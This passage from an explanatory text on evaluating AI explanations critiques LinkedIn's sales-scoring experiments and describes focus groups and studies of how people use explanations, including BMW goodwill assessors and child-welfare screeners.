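The order of the screens also makes clicks hard to interpret. A representative first saw the alert and a sentence about the customer's score, and had to click a button to see the reasons. If Yang and colleagues counted that click, they measured a choice she made before reading the explanation. She may have clicked because she had found explanations of earlier accounts useful, or because the score alone left her curious. Either way, the click shows that she was interested but doesn't show whether she made a better decision afterwards.

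### The 2021 experiments

The A/B tests that Yang and colleagues published in 2021 measured the upsell rate, which is closer to what a company wants to know. This is the number of successful upsells divided by the number of sales opportunities that representatives opened. Yang and colleagues randomly split each representative's accounts into two groups and showed the new alerts for only one. The alert group had 70% of accounts in the job-slot test and 50% in the recruiter-licence test. Both tests ran for three months. Standard errors are in brackets.

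| Product | Group | Opportunities | Upsells | Upsell rate | Average spending per account |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job slots | Alerts | 1,259 | 214 | 17.0% (1.1) | $65,733 ($4,703) |
| Job slots | No alerts | 422 | 59 | 14.0% (1.7) | $32,626 ($4,500) |
| Recruiter licences | Alerts | 115 | 11 | 9.6% (2.7) | $25,863 ($14,209) |
| Recruiter licences | No alerts | 118 | 7 | 5.9% (2.2) | $2,908 ($1,236) |

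For the upsell rates, Yang and colleagues report p = 0.084 for job slots and p = 0.214 for recruiter licences, both above the usual 0.05 threshold. They attribute the weak result for recruiter licences to hiring freezes during the COVID-19 crisis, which is plausible, since few companies were buying recruiting tools.

The counts in the table reproduce the p-values of 0.084 and 0.214 under a one-sided test, which checks only whether alerts help. A two-sided test, which also checks for harm, gives weaker evidence, with p-values of about 0.17 and 0.43. The two-sided figures seem fairer because alerts could do harm by sending people to the wrong accounts. The 0.012 for clicks in the recruiting business already matches a two-sided test.

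The spending figures are odder, because the reported p-value doesn't match the standard errors. Accounts with job-slot alerts spent $33,107 more on average than those without. The standard error of that difference is the square root of 4,703² + 4,500², or about $6,500, so the difference is about five standard errors. That should give a p-value below one in a million, but the reported value is 0.074, which would require a standard error around three times as large. Yang and colleagues don't explain the discrepancy, so it is unclear whether the standard errors or the p-value are wrong, and the reported doubling of spending is not reliable until that is settled.

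Spending on recruiter licences was 789% higher with alerts (p = 0.071). This figure is based on only 11 upsells against 7, and the standard error is more than half the average, which suggests that a few very large contracts accounted for most of the difference.

The job-slot alerts may have worked better than the upsell rate suggests. The rate is the number of upsells divided by the number of opportunities opened during the test, and the alerts can affect how many opportunities representatives open. Accounts with alerts were 70% of the total but produced 75% of the opportunities and 78% of the upsells. If the split was exactly 70/30, accounts with alerts had 28% more opportunities and 55% more upsells per account than those without. But representatives may have made time for the extra opportunities by spending less time on their accounts without alerts, which would exaggerate the difference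 between the groups.

### The 2023 experiment

Jena and colleagues ran LinkedIn's strongest test, on Account Prioritizer. They matched accounts by size, sales segment and region to make the two groups alike, then showed each representative the scores and explanations for a random half of her accounts. For the other half, she saw no scores and relied on her own knowledge, as before. The test ran for six months with about 4,500 accounts in each group. Bookings relative to renewal targets were 8.08% higher in the scored group.

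Jena and colleagues split each representative's book of accounts, instead of giving the tool to only some representatives, partly because data would come in slowly. LinkedIn has a limited number of customers and representatives, and a sale takes three to six months from first discussion to close. The researchers were also concerned that, if the scores worked, representatives without them would sell less and earn less. With the books split, every representative had scores for half of their accounts. The researchers told the representatives about the arrangement and reminded them that accounts without scores could still grow.

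Jena and colleagues also considered showing distorted, random scores for the control accounts as a placebo, but decided that this would be less fair. That seems right, because a representative could have lost commission by following a fake score. Without the placebo, though, representatives knew which accounts had the new treatment, and the researchers acknowledge that a placebo effect may remain.

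The 8.08% covers only representatives who opened the product at least once. Each has accounts in both groups, so a representative's diligence or talent can't explain the difference between the groups. But the restriction means that the result applies only to people who use the product, and can't support the paper's claim that explanations lead more people to adopt it.

Jena and colleagues measure success by dividing each account's bookings by its target and averaging the ratios, which gives every account the same weight. Suppose one customer has a target of $100,000 and renews for exactly that, while another has a target of $1,000 and buys for $2,000. The ratios are 1 and 2, and their average is 1.5, although total bookings are only 1% above the total target. An 8.08% rise in the average ratio could therefore mean a larger or smaller rise in total bookings, depending on which customers grew.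 In the abstract, Jena and colleagues describe the 8.08% as an increase in renewal bookings for the business.

Jena and colleagues give no confidence interval or p-value for the result, but a rough calculation suggests that it was probably not luck. If control accounts were near their targets on average, then with 4,500 accounts in each group, an 8% difference is statistically significant as long as the standard deviation of the ratios is below about 1.9. Most customers presumably leave, renew at about the same level or grow somewhat, which would keep the standard deviation well below that. A few small accounts that grew tenfold could still raise it substantially, and the paper doesn't report it.

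### Moving effort from one account to another

A more serious doubt is whether LinkedIn gained anything overall. Suppose Dana has 20 accounts of equal size, and each would book exactly its target if she gave it her usual attention. She now gets scores for ten of them. The scores make those accounts easier to plan for, so she spends more time on them and less on the other ten. The scored accounts reach 104% of target and the unscored ones fall to 96%. An analyst comparing the two halves would find an 8.3% lift, but Dana's total bookings haven't changed.

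The published results don't rule this out, and the extra opportunities in the job-slot test fit it. They also fit the more favorable explanation that alerts led representatives to deals they would otherwise have missed. Probably some of both happened. An analyst could check whether the control accounts had done worse by comparing them with their own past, or with the accounts of representatives who had no scores.

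Cyprus Mail reported in 2022 that the system had raised LinkedIn's subscription revenue by 8%, and cited an 8% increase in renewal bookings above normally expected growth as LinkedIn's proof. If that figure came from the same experiment, as seems likely, it is the difference between two halves of representatives' books. If the scored half gained at the expense of the other, the company's revenue would have risen by less, and perhaps not at all.

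Randomising by representative avoids the problem, because a person whose whole book has scores can't shift effort to or from unscored accounts, but it makes the sample smaller. *Enterprise Experimentation with Hierarchical Entities* (2025) describes a similar difficulty in experiments on LinkedIn's customers. Everyone under one contract has to see the same version of a product, so LinkedIn randomises contracts, not users. It has at least a hundred times fewer contracts than users, and the variance of the results can be a hundred times larger or more. The variance would increase less with sales books, which are much smaller, but the increase would still be a problem for an experiment that was already short of data.

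### Frequent and infrequent users

Jena and colleagues could not run another A/B test to find out whether using the scores more often helped, because by then every account had them. Instead, they compared representatives, defining consistent users as those active in at least four months out of twelve and infrequent users as those active in one to three. Bookings relative to target were 20.4% higher for the 280 infrequent users who became consistent than for the 596 who did not.

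To make the groups comparable, the researchers used coarsened exact matching, which sorts people into broad classes and compares only those in the same class. They based the classes on region, sales segment, length of service, and the size and spending of accounts. They also checked that bookings in the two groups had not differed significantly in the six months before the change.

These precautions deal with lasting differences between representatives, but something that changed at the same time as usage could still bias the result. A representative who decides in January to seek promotion may open the scores more often and also make more calls. Another may find that several customers are expanding, and open the product more because she has deals to prepare. Matching can't remove either effect, because the data don't include ambition or early signs that customers are expanding. The 20.4%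 is more likely too high than too low, since most reasons for opening a sales tool more often are also reasons for selling more.

LinkedIn could have avoided this. Jena and colleagues describe regular messages and other efforts to get people to use the product, which helped get 85% of representatives to open it at least once. If LinkedIn had sent those messages to a random half of infrequent users, it could have compared the bookings of everyone in that half with those of everyone in the other. A difference would have been evidence that encouraging people to use the scores raises sales, regardless of why particular people responded to the messages.

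### The missing group

In all three A/B tests, treated accounts had the model's output with an explanation, and control accounts had neither. In the click comparison, the model and the explanation changed together. In the matched comparison, both groups could read the explanations. LinkedIn has therefore published no comparison between a score alone and the same score with reasons, which a company needs to decide whether explanations are worth building.

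Taken at face value, the job-slot result is an upsell rate of 14% with no alert and 17% with an alert and its explanation. Nobody knows what the rate would be with the score alone, and LinkedIn's results are equally consistent with 14%, 17% and 18%. If it would be 14%, representatives can't use a bare score, and the explanation accounts for the whole gain. If it would be 17%, the explanation adds nothing, and LinkedIn's data scientists didn't need to group features and write templates. It might even be 18%, if reading plausible reasons makes people follow the model when they should have overruled it.

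Other evidence on this point is thin. The recruiting team's trouble with bare scores in 2020 suggests that explanations had some effect, but Cyprus Mail gives no sales figures for that period. In the same article, the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li argues that people use products such as Tylenol and Google Maps without understanding how they work because testing and monitoring have settled most doubts about them. By that argument, a representative who had seen the scores prove accurate for a year might have been willing to use them without explanations.

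During the switch in July 2021, LinkedIn could have tested what explanations add to scores by providing them for only a random half of the accounts that already had scores. It is unclear how many such accounts there were, because Jena and colleagues describe the status quo before their test as having no scores. The scores provided without explanations in 2020 may have reached only some teams or come from an earlier model.

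### A test that would isolate the explanation

*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) defines the behavioural value of an explanation as the average difference between people's accuracy with it and their accuracy without it. For a sales team, the analyst could compare sales instead of accuracy.

A suitable experiment would give every representative the scores and assign whole books at random to one of three versions:

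- the score alone
- the score with CrystalCandle's sentences
- the score with the same number of true facts about the customer, chosen at random

The last version, a placebo explanation, would show whether the model's choice of reasons matters or whether, as comments in the 2021 survey suggest, representatives mainly like having facts about a customer in one place. If representatives sold as much with random facts as with the model's reasons, LinkedIn could keep the briefing and drop the attribution method. The analyst would compare total bookings per book, so Dana would gain nothing by moving effort between accounts. The concern about pay would be smaller than in 2023, because everyone would have scores and the groups could swap versions after two or three sales cycles.

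The same paper suggests having people do the task without explanations first, which would improve both the explanations and the test. Researchers can then see what users already know and choose explanations that supply what they lack. At LinkedIn, this might have shown that experienced account directors notice falling usage without help but miss changes in a customer's hiring.

The main obstacle is size. *All about sample-size calculations for A/B testing* (2023) gives a common rule of thumb for the number of cases needed in each group:

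n ≈ 16σ²/δ²

Here δ is the smallest difference worth detecting and σ² is the variance of the outcome. The rule gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size at the 5% significance level. For a yes-or-no outcome such as an upsell, σ² is p(1 − p), where p is the rate and can be set to the midpoint of the two rates.

For a rise from 14% to 17%, the midpoint is 0.155 and the variance is 0.131. The sample-size rule gives 16 × 0.131 / 0.03², or about 2,300 opportunities in each group. The job-slot test had only 1,259 opportunities in one group and 422 in the other, so if the alerts had that effect, the test had only about a one in three chance of detecting it at the 5% level.

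Now suppose the score produces the rise to 17% and the explanation adds one more point. The variance hardly changes, but the difference is a third as large, and the rule divides by its square. Detecting a rise from 17% to 18% therefore takes 16 × 0.144 / 0.01², or about 23,000 opportunities in each group. The job-slot test collected 1,681 in three months. At that pace, comparing only the score-only and CrystalCandle groups would take nearly seven years, and including the placebo group would add more than three years.

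Randomising by representative requires a larger sample, because accounts in one book share a salesperson and so tend to have similar results. The standard correction multiplies the sample by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of accounts in a book and ρ is the correlation between their results. With 30 accounts and a correlation of 0.05, the multiplier is 2.45. Counting one opportunity per account, each group then needs about 56,000 opportunities instead of 23,000, which means nearly 1,900 representatives. The 5,000 or so representatives who had these recommendations were spread over four lines of business. Zhao and colleagues tested the successor system without randomising, and gave the low statistical power of small groups as one reason.

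A company of LinkedIn's size could find out whether explanations have a large effect on sales, but it would struggle to detect a modest one. It might reasonably decide to use explanations anyway, since a gain of one percentage point on thousands of contracts is a lot of money. In that case it should acknowledge that it hasn't shown that they increase sales.

An easier test would measure decisions instead of sales. The company could take past accounts whose outcomes it knows, remove the names, and ask representatives to predict which customers bought more. Each representative would judge some accounts with the score alone and others with the explanation added. By the rule of thumb, detecting a rise in accuracy from 70% to 75% would take about 1,280 judgements of each kind, which 64 people could provide by judging 40 accounts each. Nobody's pay would depend on the result, and the company wouldn't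 have to wait six months for sales to close. Researchers have run experiments with fraud analysts that separate score from explanation, though a fraud analyst's decision is easier to mark as right or wrong than a salesperson's. Past sales would show whether representatives had spotted the likely buyers, but not whether they had spotted customers like Pell Dental, whom a visit would sway.

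## Focus groups about explanations: how they are run and what they establish

In a focus group, a moderator gives a few users something to discuss and lets them respond to one another. A researcher then looks for themes in the transcript. The session takes an afternoon, whereas an experiment that could detect a modest effect on sales might take LinkedIn years. A company can run a focus group before it builds explanations, while it is choosing between designs, or after staff have started using the explanations. The company learns what some users want and misunderstand, but their opinions are a poor guide to whether explanations improve their decisions.

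### Running a group

The researcher first decides whom to invite. In *Better Together?*, Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2025) studied how people use explanations of an Austrian algorithm that scores job-seekers. They ran separate groups for job-seekers, employment-service workers and the general public, with three to five people in each. Sessions lasted about 90 minutes, and each participant received €30. The team followed Krueger's guidance on composing and moderating focus groups.

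Small groups give everyone time to speak. In a 90-minute session with 15 minutes of introductions, five people get 15 minutes each and ten get half that. A larger group brings in more experience, but a quiet member can go unheard. Separating roles helps because people speak less freely in front of those with power over them. If Dana's manager bought the scoring system and is sitting next to her, she may not admit that she ignores it. The researcher should also invite representatives who rarely open the product, since those who volunteer to discuss it probably like it.

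The moderator works from a guide, a list of questions with a time for each, so that different groups cover the same ground. "Would you like to see the reasons for a score?" is a bad question because agreeing takes no effort. It is better to give people a task, such as "Here is an account. What would you do next, and what else would you need to know?", because their difficulties with it are more informative than what they say they want. Schmude and colleagues gave their groups the case of a fictional job-seeker, Harald G., and asked which support he would receive and whether he could appeal. They had first tested the material on three pilot groups made up of different people.

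Afterwards the researcher codes the transcript by labelling each passage with a short description of its content. If a representative says, "It lost 113 people, so is that good or bad?", the code might be "direction of effect unclear". Other codes might be "doesn't know what the figure is compared with" and "can't tell which reason matters most", and all three could form a theme about missing information on how features affect the score. Schmude and colleagues went through their transcripts twice, first to develop codes and then to refine them. They also compared participants' behaviour with mechanisms that earlier research had linked to good and bad group work. A second coder can check whether the labels depend on who assigns them.

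The number of people who voice a theme in a focus group is weak evidence of how common that view is. If four of five representatives say they want shorter explanations, three of them may be agreeing with whoever spoke first.

### When to stop adding groups

Schmude and colleagues cite research suggesting that saturation should determine the number of participants. Code saturation happens when new sessions stop producing new codes. Meaning saturation happens when new sessions stop adding to the researcher's understanding of the existing codes, and it usually takes longer. For example, a researcher may hear in the first group that representatives distrust the usage figures, but learn only in the fifth that this is because some customers share log-ins.

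If a theme would come up in a share p of all possible groups, the chance that it comes up in at least one of n groups is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| How often the theme comes up | 2 groups | 4 groups | 8 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| In half of groups | 75% | 94% | over 99% |
| In one group in five | 36% | 59% | 83% |
| In one group in ten | 19% | 34% | 57% |

Four groups will probably find the common complaints, but they have a 41% chance of missing a problem that comes up in one group in five. A missed problem may be the serious one, such as an explanation that misleads only representatives who serve a certain kind of customer. The formula assumes that the groups are independent and similar. If experienced and new representatives have different problems, the company needs enough groups of each.

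### A protocol for sales staff

Norwood's recruitment website could use the following plan for a session with five representatives and no managers. It takes 90 minutes.

1. Before the session, a data scientist picks six accounts from last year whose outcomes the company knows, and removes the names. None of them belongs to anyone in the room. In two cases the model was badly wrong: one customer with a high score left, and one with a low score bought more. The representatives know that the model makes mistakes, but not how many of the six are mistakes.
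2. The moderator spends ten minutes on introductions and explains that nobody will pass individual answers to management.
3. Each case takes ten minutes. The representatives see the facts about the account and privately write down the chance that it will buy more and what they would do next. They then see the score and write again, and then the explanation and write a third time. Only then do they talk.
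4. In the discussion, the moderator asks which sentence changed anyone's mind, which sentence was unclear, and what a representative would want to check before calling the customer.
5. In the last 20 minutes, the moderator reveals all six outcomes. The group returns to the two wrong scores and discusses whether anything in the explanations should have warned them.

The focus group includes cases the model scored incorrectly because any explanation looks good beside a correct score, and representatives who see only successes can't find out whether the reasons would help them notice a failure. The moderator reveals the outcomes only at the end so that an early mistake doesn't affect how people treat later scores.

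The private answers provide a record that the discussion can't change. Suppose Dana gives an account a 30% chance of buying, and then the most successful salesperson in the room says that it obviously will. Dana may then say 60%, or say nothing, but her slip still shows 30%. Schmude and colleagues similarly gave each participant paper slips in a different colour and a container that hid the answers from the others. They collected these answers before and after people worked with the explanations, and checked the discussions for groupthink, in which members value agreement over argument.

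Five people judging six accounts produce 30 sets of answers, far too few to measure accuracy. Everyone also sees the score before the explanation, so answers could change at the third step because people have had longer to think. But the slips can still point to a problem. If four of the five privately doubted the high score of the customer who left, then gave up their doubts after reading the explanation, the company should investigate before releasing it, even if all five said they liked it.

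### Choosing an explanation at a car manufacturer

Haas, Hegestweiler and colleagues (2024), in *Stakeholder-centric explanations for black-box decisions*, used focus groups in a more limited way, to improve two questionnaires at BMW. Customers sometimes ask a car manufacturer to pay for repairs that the warranty doesn't cover. Such payments are called goodwill, and at BMW an assessor decides what share of the cost the company pays. A model trained on assessors' past decisions can recommend a share in steps of 10%, but staff were reluctant to rely on it because its recommendations came without reasons.

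The researchers, two of whom worked at BMW, met representatives of the groups with an interest in the model and sorted them into three roles. Assessors would use the recommendations, IT specialists ran the system, and business specialists, managers and auditors checked that it followed company policy. The researchers then wrote a survey about four kinds of explanation: feature attributions, rules, typical past cases and counterfactuals. Team leads from the assessors and the business side reviewed drafts in focus groups until non-technical staff could understand the questions. After the first survey, the researchers built explanations from SHAP values and used focus groups again to refine a second survey.

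| Role | First survey | Second survey |
|---|---|---|
| Assessors | 16 | 11 |
| IT specialists | 12 | 6 |
| Business specialists, managers and auditors | 8 | 6 |
| Total | 36 | 23 |

In the first survey, respondents rated every kind of explanation as useful, with little difference between them. Haas and colleagues suspect that many had not understood the differences, even though focus groups had checked the wording. Team leads can say whether a sentence is clear to them, but an assessor who reads a short description of a counterfactual may still be unable to imagine working with one. The second survey showed the actual designs, and the answers differed more.

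The survey offered four explanation designs, two graphs and two texts. The most popular was a text that gave the reasons for and against the customer's request and compared the model's recommendation with the amount the dealer had asked for. About half of all respondents and nearly two-thirds of the assessors chose it. The confidence interval for all respondents runs from 31% to 69%. Its midpoint is exactly 50%, which is impossible if 23 people each chose one design, so a few may have skipped the question or picked more than one.

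Haas and colleagues had not expected staff to prefer text to graphs. They suggest text feels natural to people without technical training, which is plausible. But the preferred text also included the comparison with the dealer's request, which the plainer text did not. Assessors have to answer that request, so they may have chosen the design for its content rather than its format. Adding the same comparison to a graph would have shown which mattered.

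The survey then asked respondents whether they agreed with three statements: that the explanation had increased their trust in the system, that they would follow the suggestion because of the explanation, and that the explanation would help them finish faster. The median answer to each was "agree". The reported rise in trust rests entirely on these answers. Haas and colleagues did not measure trust before people saw the explanations, so respondents were remembering or inferring the rise. The researchers also found no significant difference between the answers of the three roles, but with 23 people only a large difference would have shown up.

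Haas and colleagues did not measure assessors' decisions. The second statement comes closest, but willingness to follow a suggestion "because of the explanation" is desirable only if the suggestion is right. The researchers recognise this risk and propose monitoring assessors for signs that they are following the model automatically. Decision quality would be hard to measure because there is no record of the right payment, and the model imitates past assessors, who may have been too generous or too strict. But they could have asked a panel of senior assessors to mark some recommendations as clearly wrong, then counted how often other assessors overruled those recommendations with and without the explanation.

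In the technical tests, the researchers made tiny changes to requests, such as a one-month difference in the car's age, and compared the explanations. The two or three most important features usually stayed the same, but the top five changed in about half of the cases. Because the text designs list features in order of importance, two nearly identical requests could get noticeably different lists. The focus groups could not have found this weakness, since a person reading one well-written list has no reason to suspect it.

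### The same explanations, in groups and alone

Haas and colleagues say little about what happened in their focus groups. Schmude and colleagues recorded theirs, and also gave the same explanations to people working alone. Of their 43 participants, 31 took part in eight groups and 12 were interviewed individually. All were novices in AI, but several groups consisted of domain experts such as job counsellors and trainers, who knew about employment in the way Dana knows about her customers.

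The explanations were 36 cards, each with a question and a short answer. They covered the algorithm's data, its calculations, its use by counsellors and its purpose. Participants began with the basic cards and could ask for more detailed ones. They answered four questions about Harald G. and decided whether Austria should use the algorithm. A private company had built it for the employment agency, but it never went into live use.

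Group members divided the work by reading different cards, explaining them to one another and giving the numbers to whoever was best with them. They also drew on their own experience. In a group of employment staff, one participant read out that a woman with a degree who would work in IT had a 30% chance of employment, while a man with only compulsory schooling who worked in cleaning had a 52% chance. Another participant thought this odd because the woman had skills that the IT industry needs. Reading the card aloud prompted the sort of check an employer would hope for.

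People working alone did better than groups on the questions about Harald. They asked for at least as many cards, and often worked out his exact chance of employment, which none of the groups did. Group members lost their train of thought or settled for a guess that sounded reasonable to the others. In the two groups of job-seekers, some people gave up, and one said they were "too stupid for that". The best discussions took place among counsellors and trainers who already knew and trusted each other.

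The comparison doesn't prove that groups make people worse at such tasks. Schmude and colleagues did not assign participants to groups or interviews at random, and 11 of the 12 people interviewed alone had been to university, compared with 15 of the 31 in groups. The people interviewed alone also had 20 minutes for the questions, while the groups had 15. Education can't fully explain the difference, because one group in which three of the four members had degrees still failed to calculate Harald's score. A company should at least not assume that a group's answer shows what each member could work out alone.

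Most participants gave their understanding the same rating before and after using the cards, yet told the interviewer that it had improved. One said they would still call it good, but that it was now a much better-informed "good". People seem to rate their understanding relative to how much they know there is to understand, and the cards had shown them that there was more. With only a before-and-after questionnaire, the explanations would have appeared to have no effect.

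### Liking an explanation and doing better with it

Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) found in *Proxy tasks and subjective measures can be misleading in evaluating explainable AI systems* that neither people's ratings nor their results on proxy tasks predicted how well they performed on real decisions, according to the summary in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025). Proxy tasks are simplified exercises that stand in for the decision, such as guessing what the AI will say. In a later study, Buçinca and colleagues tested designs that force people to think, such as making them decide before seeing the AI's advice. These designs reduced over-reliance more than simple explanations did, but participants liked them less, so a focus group asked to choose between the designs might well have picked a less effective one.

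Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, used placebo explanations to compare users' ratings with their performance. Online workers solved chess puzzles that turned on one of two tactics, forks and pins. They worked through up to ten practice puzzles and saw the best move when they made a mistake. One group saw only the move. A second group also read a placebo such as "This move is the most advantageous", which adds nothing to the recommendation. A third group instead read a useful reason, for example that the move "forks the king and rook with your pawn". All three groups then solved up to five test puzzles without help.

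The score for each puzzle was one divided by the square root of moves times seconds. Finding the two correct moves in 30 seconds would score 1/√60, or 0.129, and finding them in 48 seconds would score 0.102.

| Explanation in practice | Average practice score | Average test score | People in the test after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.119 | 0.110 | 20 |
| Placebo | 0.130 | 0.102 | 25 |
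| Useful reason | 0.126 | 0.129 | 25 |

People who had read useful reasons did significantly better in the test than people who had read placebos (p = 0.024). However, the three groups did not differ significantly in how satisfied they were with the practice or the AI, or in how well they thought the AI had explained its moves. If anything, the group with useful reasons rated the explanations slightly lower.

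However, useful reasons were not significantly better than no explanation, which is the comparison an employer would care about most. Shymanski and colleagues had also predicted that placebos would satisfy people more than no explanation, but they didn't. This may be because the screen blurred whenever an explanation appeared, which could have annoyed people. The researchers discarded 163 of the 371 test attempts as unfinished, too slow or too full of errors, leaving 70 people. With so few people, the lack of a significant difference in satisfaction doesn't show that satisfaction was equal, but it does show that a survey of this size would have missed a difference that appeared in the puzzle results.

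The chess players were learning a skill that they would later use alone, whereas Dana will still have the score next month and needs to know when to follow it. Spillner and colleagues studied this kind of decision. Their online participants, none of them experts in student support, predicted whether Portuguese university students would graduate or drop out, then saw the AI's suggestion and chose again. Some received no explanation, and the others saw how important each feature was, shown as coloured highlights in the data, a bar chart or a text. The analysis covers 283 people and is exploratory, because the researchers changed their questions after seeing how people behaved.

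Participants' accuracy rose from 65.5% on their first choice to 72.3% on their second. The AI alone was right 73% of the time, so participants did about as well with its help as they would have by always following it. When the AI disagreed with their first choice, they switched to its answer in 48% of cases where it was right and 34% of cases where it was wrong, so they could tell good advice from bad to some extent.

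Text was the most persuasive format, especially for people with no experience of AI. When they disagreed with the AI and were given a text explanation, they switched to its answer almost as often when it was wrong (73%) as when it was right (77%). People with AI experience who read the same kind of text switched 37% of the time when the AI was wrong and 51% when it was right. These subgroup figures are descriptive and may come from small samples, but they make BMW's choice of text look less safe than the survey suggested. Assessors know their subject far better than these participants knew theirs, which may protect them, but only measuring their decisions would show whether it does.

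Spillner and colleagues also found that most people weren't reading the explanations. One explanation contained a hidden instruction to choose the wrong answer, and 87% of the participants who had passed an ordinary attention check missed it. The AI agreed with everyone's first choice in that task, and people generally spent about half as long on their second choice when the AI agreed with them. In a focus group, by contrast, the moderator shows people an explanation and asks them to discuss it, so they read it carefully, which they may never do at work, before giving their opinion of it.

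All this evidence comes from members of the public doing unfamiliar tasks for small payments. Domain experts may be better judges of what helps them, and experiments that measured fraud analysts' decisions test this more directly. Until a company has measured its own staff's decisions in this way, it should treat their approval of an explanation as a reason to expect that they will use it, but not as evidence that they will use it well.

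### What an experiment would have missed

A defender of focus groups can reply that experiments test only what researchers think to test. A/B tests of LinkedIn's alerts could have shown lower sales but not the reason for them, so they would never have revealed that "distinct countries of job posts" had two meanings.

In one example from the Austrian transcripts, a group of job counsellors and trainers was asked whether Harald could change the data stored about him, for instance to correct an error. They began discussing whether he could get married, have children or switch careers, because they had taken "change the data" to mean "change his life". One of them asked what "change" meant, but the group moved on and agreed that he could. An experimenter who recorded only a yes or a no would have marked the answer right or wrong without knowing that the group was answering a different question.

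Another group could not see why the general weights on one card differed from the exact calculation on another. The researchers had put the exact weights on a more detailed card to keep the basic one simple, which hid the information the group needed. The group's confusion showed where the explanation was flawed, whereas an accuracy figure would have shown only that people got the question wrong.

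This reply is convincing but limited. It supports using focus groups to find needs and faults, and experiments to test whether the repaired explanation helps. A company that runs only experiments may carefully measure the effect of a badly worded sentence, while relying on focus groups alone may produce a clear, popular explanation that persuades staff to follow the model when it is wrong. It is better to run the focus group first, because it costs much less than an experiment and lets the company remove faults that would otherwise spoil the experiment.

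### Language models as participants

Recruiting domain experts is slow whichever method a company uses, so researchers have tried replacing them with language models. Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026), in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, adapted five published studies and had 14 models stand in for the human participants. They tested whether the models would rank different kinds of explanation from most to least effective in the same order as people had, and did not expect them to reproduce people's exact answers. A rank correlation of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation and −1 means the reverse order.

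| What people did in the original study | What the researchers ranked | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Rated how likely they were to see a recommended film | 6 kinds of explanation | 0.76 |
| Learned to make predictions about blood alcohol | 3 kinds | 0.71 |
| Classified cases, with or without AI advice | 3 conditions | 0.67 |
| Improved a model by editing its training data | 3 kinds | 0.57 |
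| Rated their willingness to follow advice after a loan rejection | Plans of differing difficulty | 0.51 |

The averages are all positive, which is encouraging, but the three-way comparisons are easy to overrate. Three options have only six possible orders, so random guessing would produce the correct order one time in six and a positive correlation half the time. Agreement across many models is better evidence than any single result, though models trained on similar text may share mistakes.

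The study on improving a model, which involved 70 healthcare professionals, was the closest to domain experts at work. Twelve of the 14 language models tended towards the same ranking as the human participants, but the whole confidence interval was above zero for only five of them. The other two, both recent Claude models, tended towards the reverse ranking. Kenny and colleagues note that rankings are fragile when the differences between human groups are small or the explanations overlap, as they did here. Companies are often in this position, choosing between two versions of the same explanation.

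Two of the five studies measured stated intentions, so a model that matched their results would reproduce what participants said they would do, which may differ from what they actually do. None of the five was a focus group, so Kenny and colleagues tested whether models can rank explanations that researchers have already designed, not whether models can discover what users need or where they get confused. A model playing Dana might produce sensible complaints about sales software in general, but its complaints would not reflect Norwood's second depot or the settled invoice unless somebody had supplied those details.

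Kenny and colleagues suggest using their method to narrow down a list of candidate explanations before user testing, which they don't expect it to replace. For Norwood's website, that could mean dropping the weakest of six designs before asking five busy representatives to give up 90 minutes.

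## Child-welfare screeners: the questions users ask and what explanations answer

In the United States, a teacher, relative or neighbour who suspects child abuse or neglect can report it to the local child protection agency. Screeners then decide whether to investigate the report ("screen it in") or only keep it on record ("screen it out"). A screener who screens out a true report may leave a child in danger, while an unnecessary investigation can distress a family for years and damage the parents' careers. *Sibyl* (Zytek, Liu and colleagues, 2021) reports that American agencies screened in 56% of the 4.3 million reports they received in 2018, and found abuse or neglect in 16.8% of those, or about 9% of all reports.

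Some counties now give screeners a risk score. Like LinkedIn's representatives, screeners found a score on its own hard to use. Researchers also watched the screeners work, so the reasons are much clearer than they are for the representatives.

### What was wrong with the score

Zytek and colleagues worked for a year with 19 social workers and supervisors in a Colorado county that was introducing a risk score. The model behind the score is linear, like the toy formula for Norwood Freight, but has 461 features, including the ages of the child and parents, earlier reports and court cases. It estimates how likely the child is to leave home under a removal order or similar measure within two years, and converts that likelihood to a score from 1 to 20.

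The researchers first spent two days watching teams of screeners work without the score. A team took five to ten minutes on each report, mostly to discuss the details of the case, particularly to list the facts that made abuse more likely ("risk factors") or less likely ("protective factors") and weigh them against each other. The final discussion took a minute or two.

In a later session, three teams each decided seven to nine real past reports, this time with the score, and then told the researchers how they had used it. They often hadn't used it, and they tended to ignore it when it disagreed with their intuition, even though a score can only improve a decision by changing it. They had no good way to settle a disagreement, although one team reviewed the family's history again after seeing a surprisingly high score. One team said it didn't know enough about what the score meant to use it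 accurately, and worried that people would look at the number and stop thinking.

The researchers then asked all 19 what else they would like to see. Screeners wanted to know why the model gave a score, how much each factor mattered, and what could change about a child's situation to reduce the risk. Screeners can't answer the last question with this model, because it predicts removals and doesn't estimate the effect of any action.

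### Five displays

Zytek and colleagues designed five displays, showed the screeners mock-ups of them, and built four into a tool for a formal test. They called features "factors" because screeners already used that word.

| Display | What it shows | Screeners' reaction to the mock-up | Helpful in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case-Specific Details | Each factor's SHAP contribution to this score | The most interesting; they wanted risk and protective factors side by side | 91.8% of analyses |
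| Factor Distributions | Removal rate and typical factor values among past children with the same score | Too much for a live decision, useful for training | 20.5% |
| Sandbox | The new score if the user changes some factors | People might take it as advice; useful for supervisors reviewing decisions | 16.4% |
| Factor Importance | Which factors matter most to the model in general | Too much for a live decision, useful for training | 0% |
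| Similar Cases | The histories of past children with similar factor values | Might bias decisions | Not tested |

Thirteen screeners took part in the test. Each saw up to seven descriptions of suspected abuse, each shown with a score and the displays. They decided whether to screen each report in and answered questions about the score and the tool. Together they completed 73 analyses.

Screeners overwhelmingly preferred SHAP contributions, but the tool's design probably exaggerated this preference. The page that showed them, Case-Specific Details, opened first, and screeners are used to deciding quickly. In an earlier trial, twelve data scientists and social scientists with no screening experience found the same page helpful in 90.7% of analyses. Since they liked it as much as the screeners did, its popularity is weak evidence that it suits the job.

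The most common reason screeners gave for trusting the model was that its score agreed with their own view. This reason appeared in ten of the 41 answers from screeners who trusted the model at least moderately. Relying on agreement produces trust in the cases where the score makes no difference, although it is a sensible way to judge a new colleague. Three of the 12 answers from screeners with little or no trust mentioned an important fact that the model hadn't considered, such as that the case was one for the police.

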